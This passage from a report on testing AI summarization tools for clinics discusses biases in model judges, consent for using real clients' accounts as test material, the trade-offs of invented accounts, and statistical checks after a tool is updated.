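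Judges also seem to favor the way models write. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters choose between human and AI summaries of the same articles. The models rarely chose the human summary, and for all but one, the preference for the AI summary grew as the two summaries shared fewer words. Fang and colleagues didn't ask people which summaries were better, so some of the preference may be deserved. But a judge like this could choose a smooth note over a caseworker's plain one full of quotations.

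When Fang and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders, many judges also kept choosing whichever came first, or whichever came second, most often when the two were similar. Anyone using a judge this way should therefore run each comparison in both orders and count a changed answer as a tie. It is safer still to replace "Which summary is better?" with a question whose answer a person can check, such as "Can the nurse learn from this summary that the husband goes through her phone?"

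People should also check a sample of the judge's answers at each severity grade. In *CARE*, an AI labeler found only 48% of the fabrications that clinicians had marked in consultation summaries. A judge can look accurate overall because most sentences contain no error.

### Real accounts, invented accounts and consent

Real accounts are the most realistic test material, but someone who writes to a clinic for help hasn't agreed to have their account used in a test. Testers need consent even if they remove names, because a husband or neighbor may easily recognize a woman who fainted at work last month and has an eviction hearing in nine days. The request for consent should explain who will read the account, how long they will keep it and how to withdraw consent. Testers should wait to ask until she is no longer in crisis, and they shouldn't send the request to a phone her husband reads. Her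 consent doesn't cover her husband, so testers should also change the details that identify him.

Privacy also limits what outsiders can check. Lin and colleagues published their code but couldn't share the hospital notes, even with identities removed. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only two of those studies tested a model on data from elsewhere, and only one analyzed the risks to patients.

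Anyone can share invented accounts, and their authors know exactly what each one discloses, but the accounts tend to be too tidy. Draper and colleagues warn that their acted consultations may understate the errors in ordinary practice, where people interrupt and behave unpredictably. When Fox and colleagues moved from constructed notes to notes from real products, none of their thresholds for flagging a note carried over. An author who knows that a disclosure matters may state it too clearly. People who have lived through eviction or abuse could write more convincing accounts, with the hesitation and irrelevant detail that make real ones hard to summarize. A sensible plan would use invented accounts for most of the testing and a smaller set of real ones, with consent, to check the results. Developers must keep both sets out of training, or the model may learn the answers.

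### Checking after release

After a tool passes, its supplier may update the model, or people may start using it for new kinds of account. A clinic should keep a fixed set of test accounts and run them again after every update. Since the old and new versions summarize the same accounts, McNemar's test works here too. If the new version loses 15 disclosures that the old one kept and keeps 5 that the old one lost, the statistic is 100/20, or 5, and the clinic has good reason to delay the update.

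The fixed set won't include new kinds of account, so reviewers also need a random sample of summaries in use, handled under the same privacy rules as the rest of the file. The seven reports to the Home Office inbox suggest that waiting for complaints is not enough. With a small sample, though, chance could easily hide a rise in serious omissions for several months. A clinic that checks 100 summaries a month would expect one serious omission at a true rate of 1% and only three at 3%.

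Lin and colleagues' automatic screening method took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary, so a hospital could run it on every summary and have clinicians review what it finds. The hospital would still need the random sample to learn what the screening misses.
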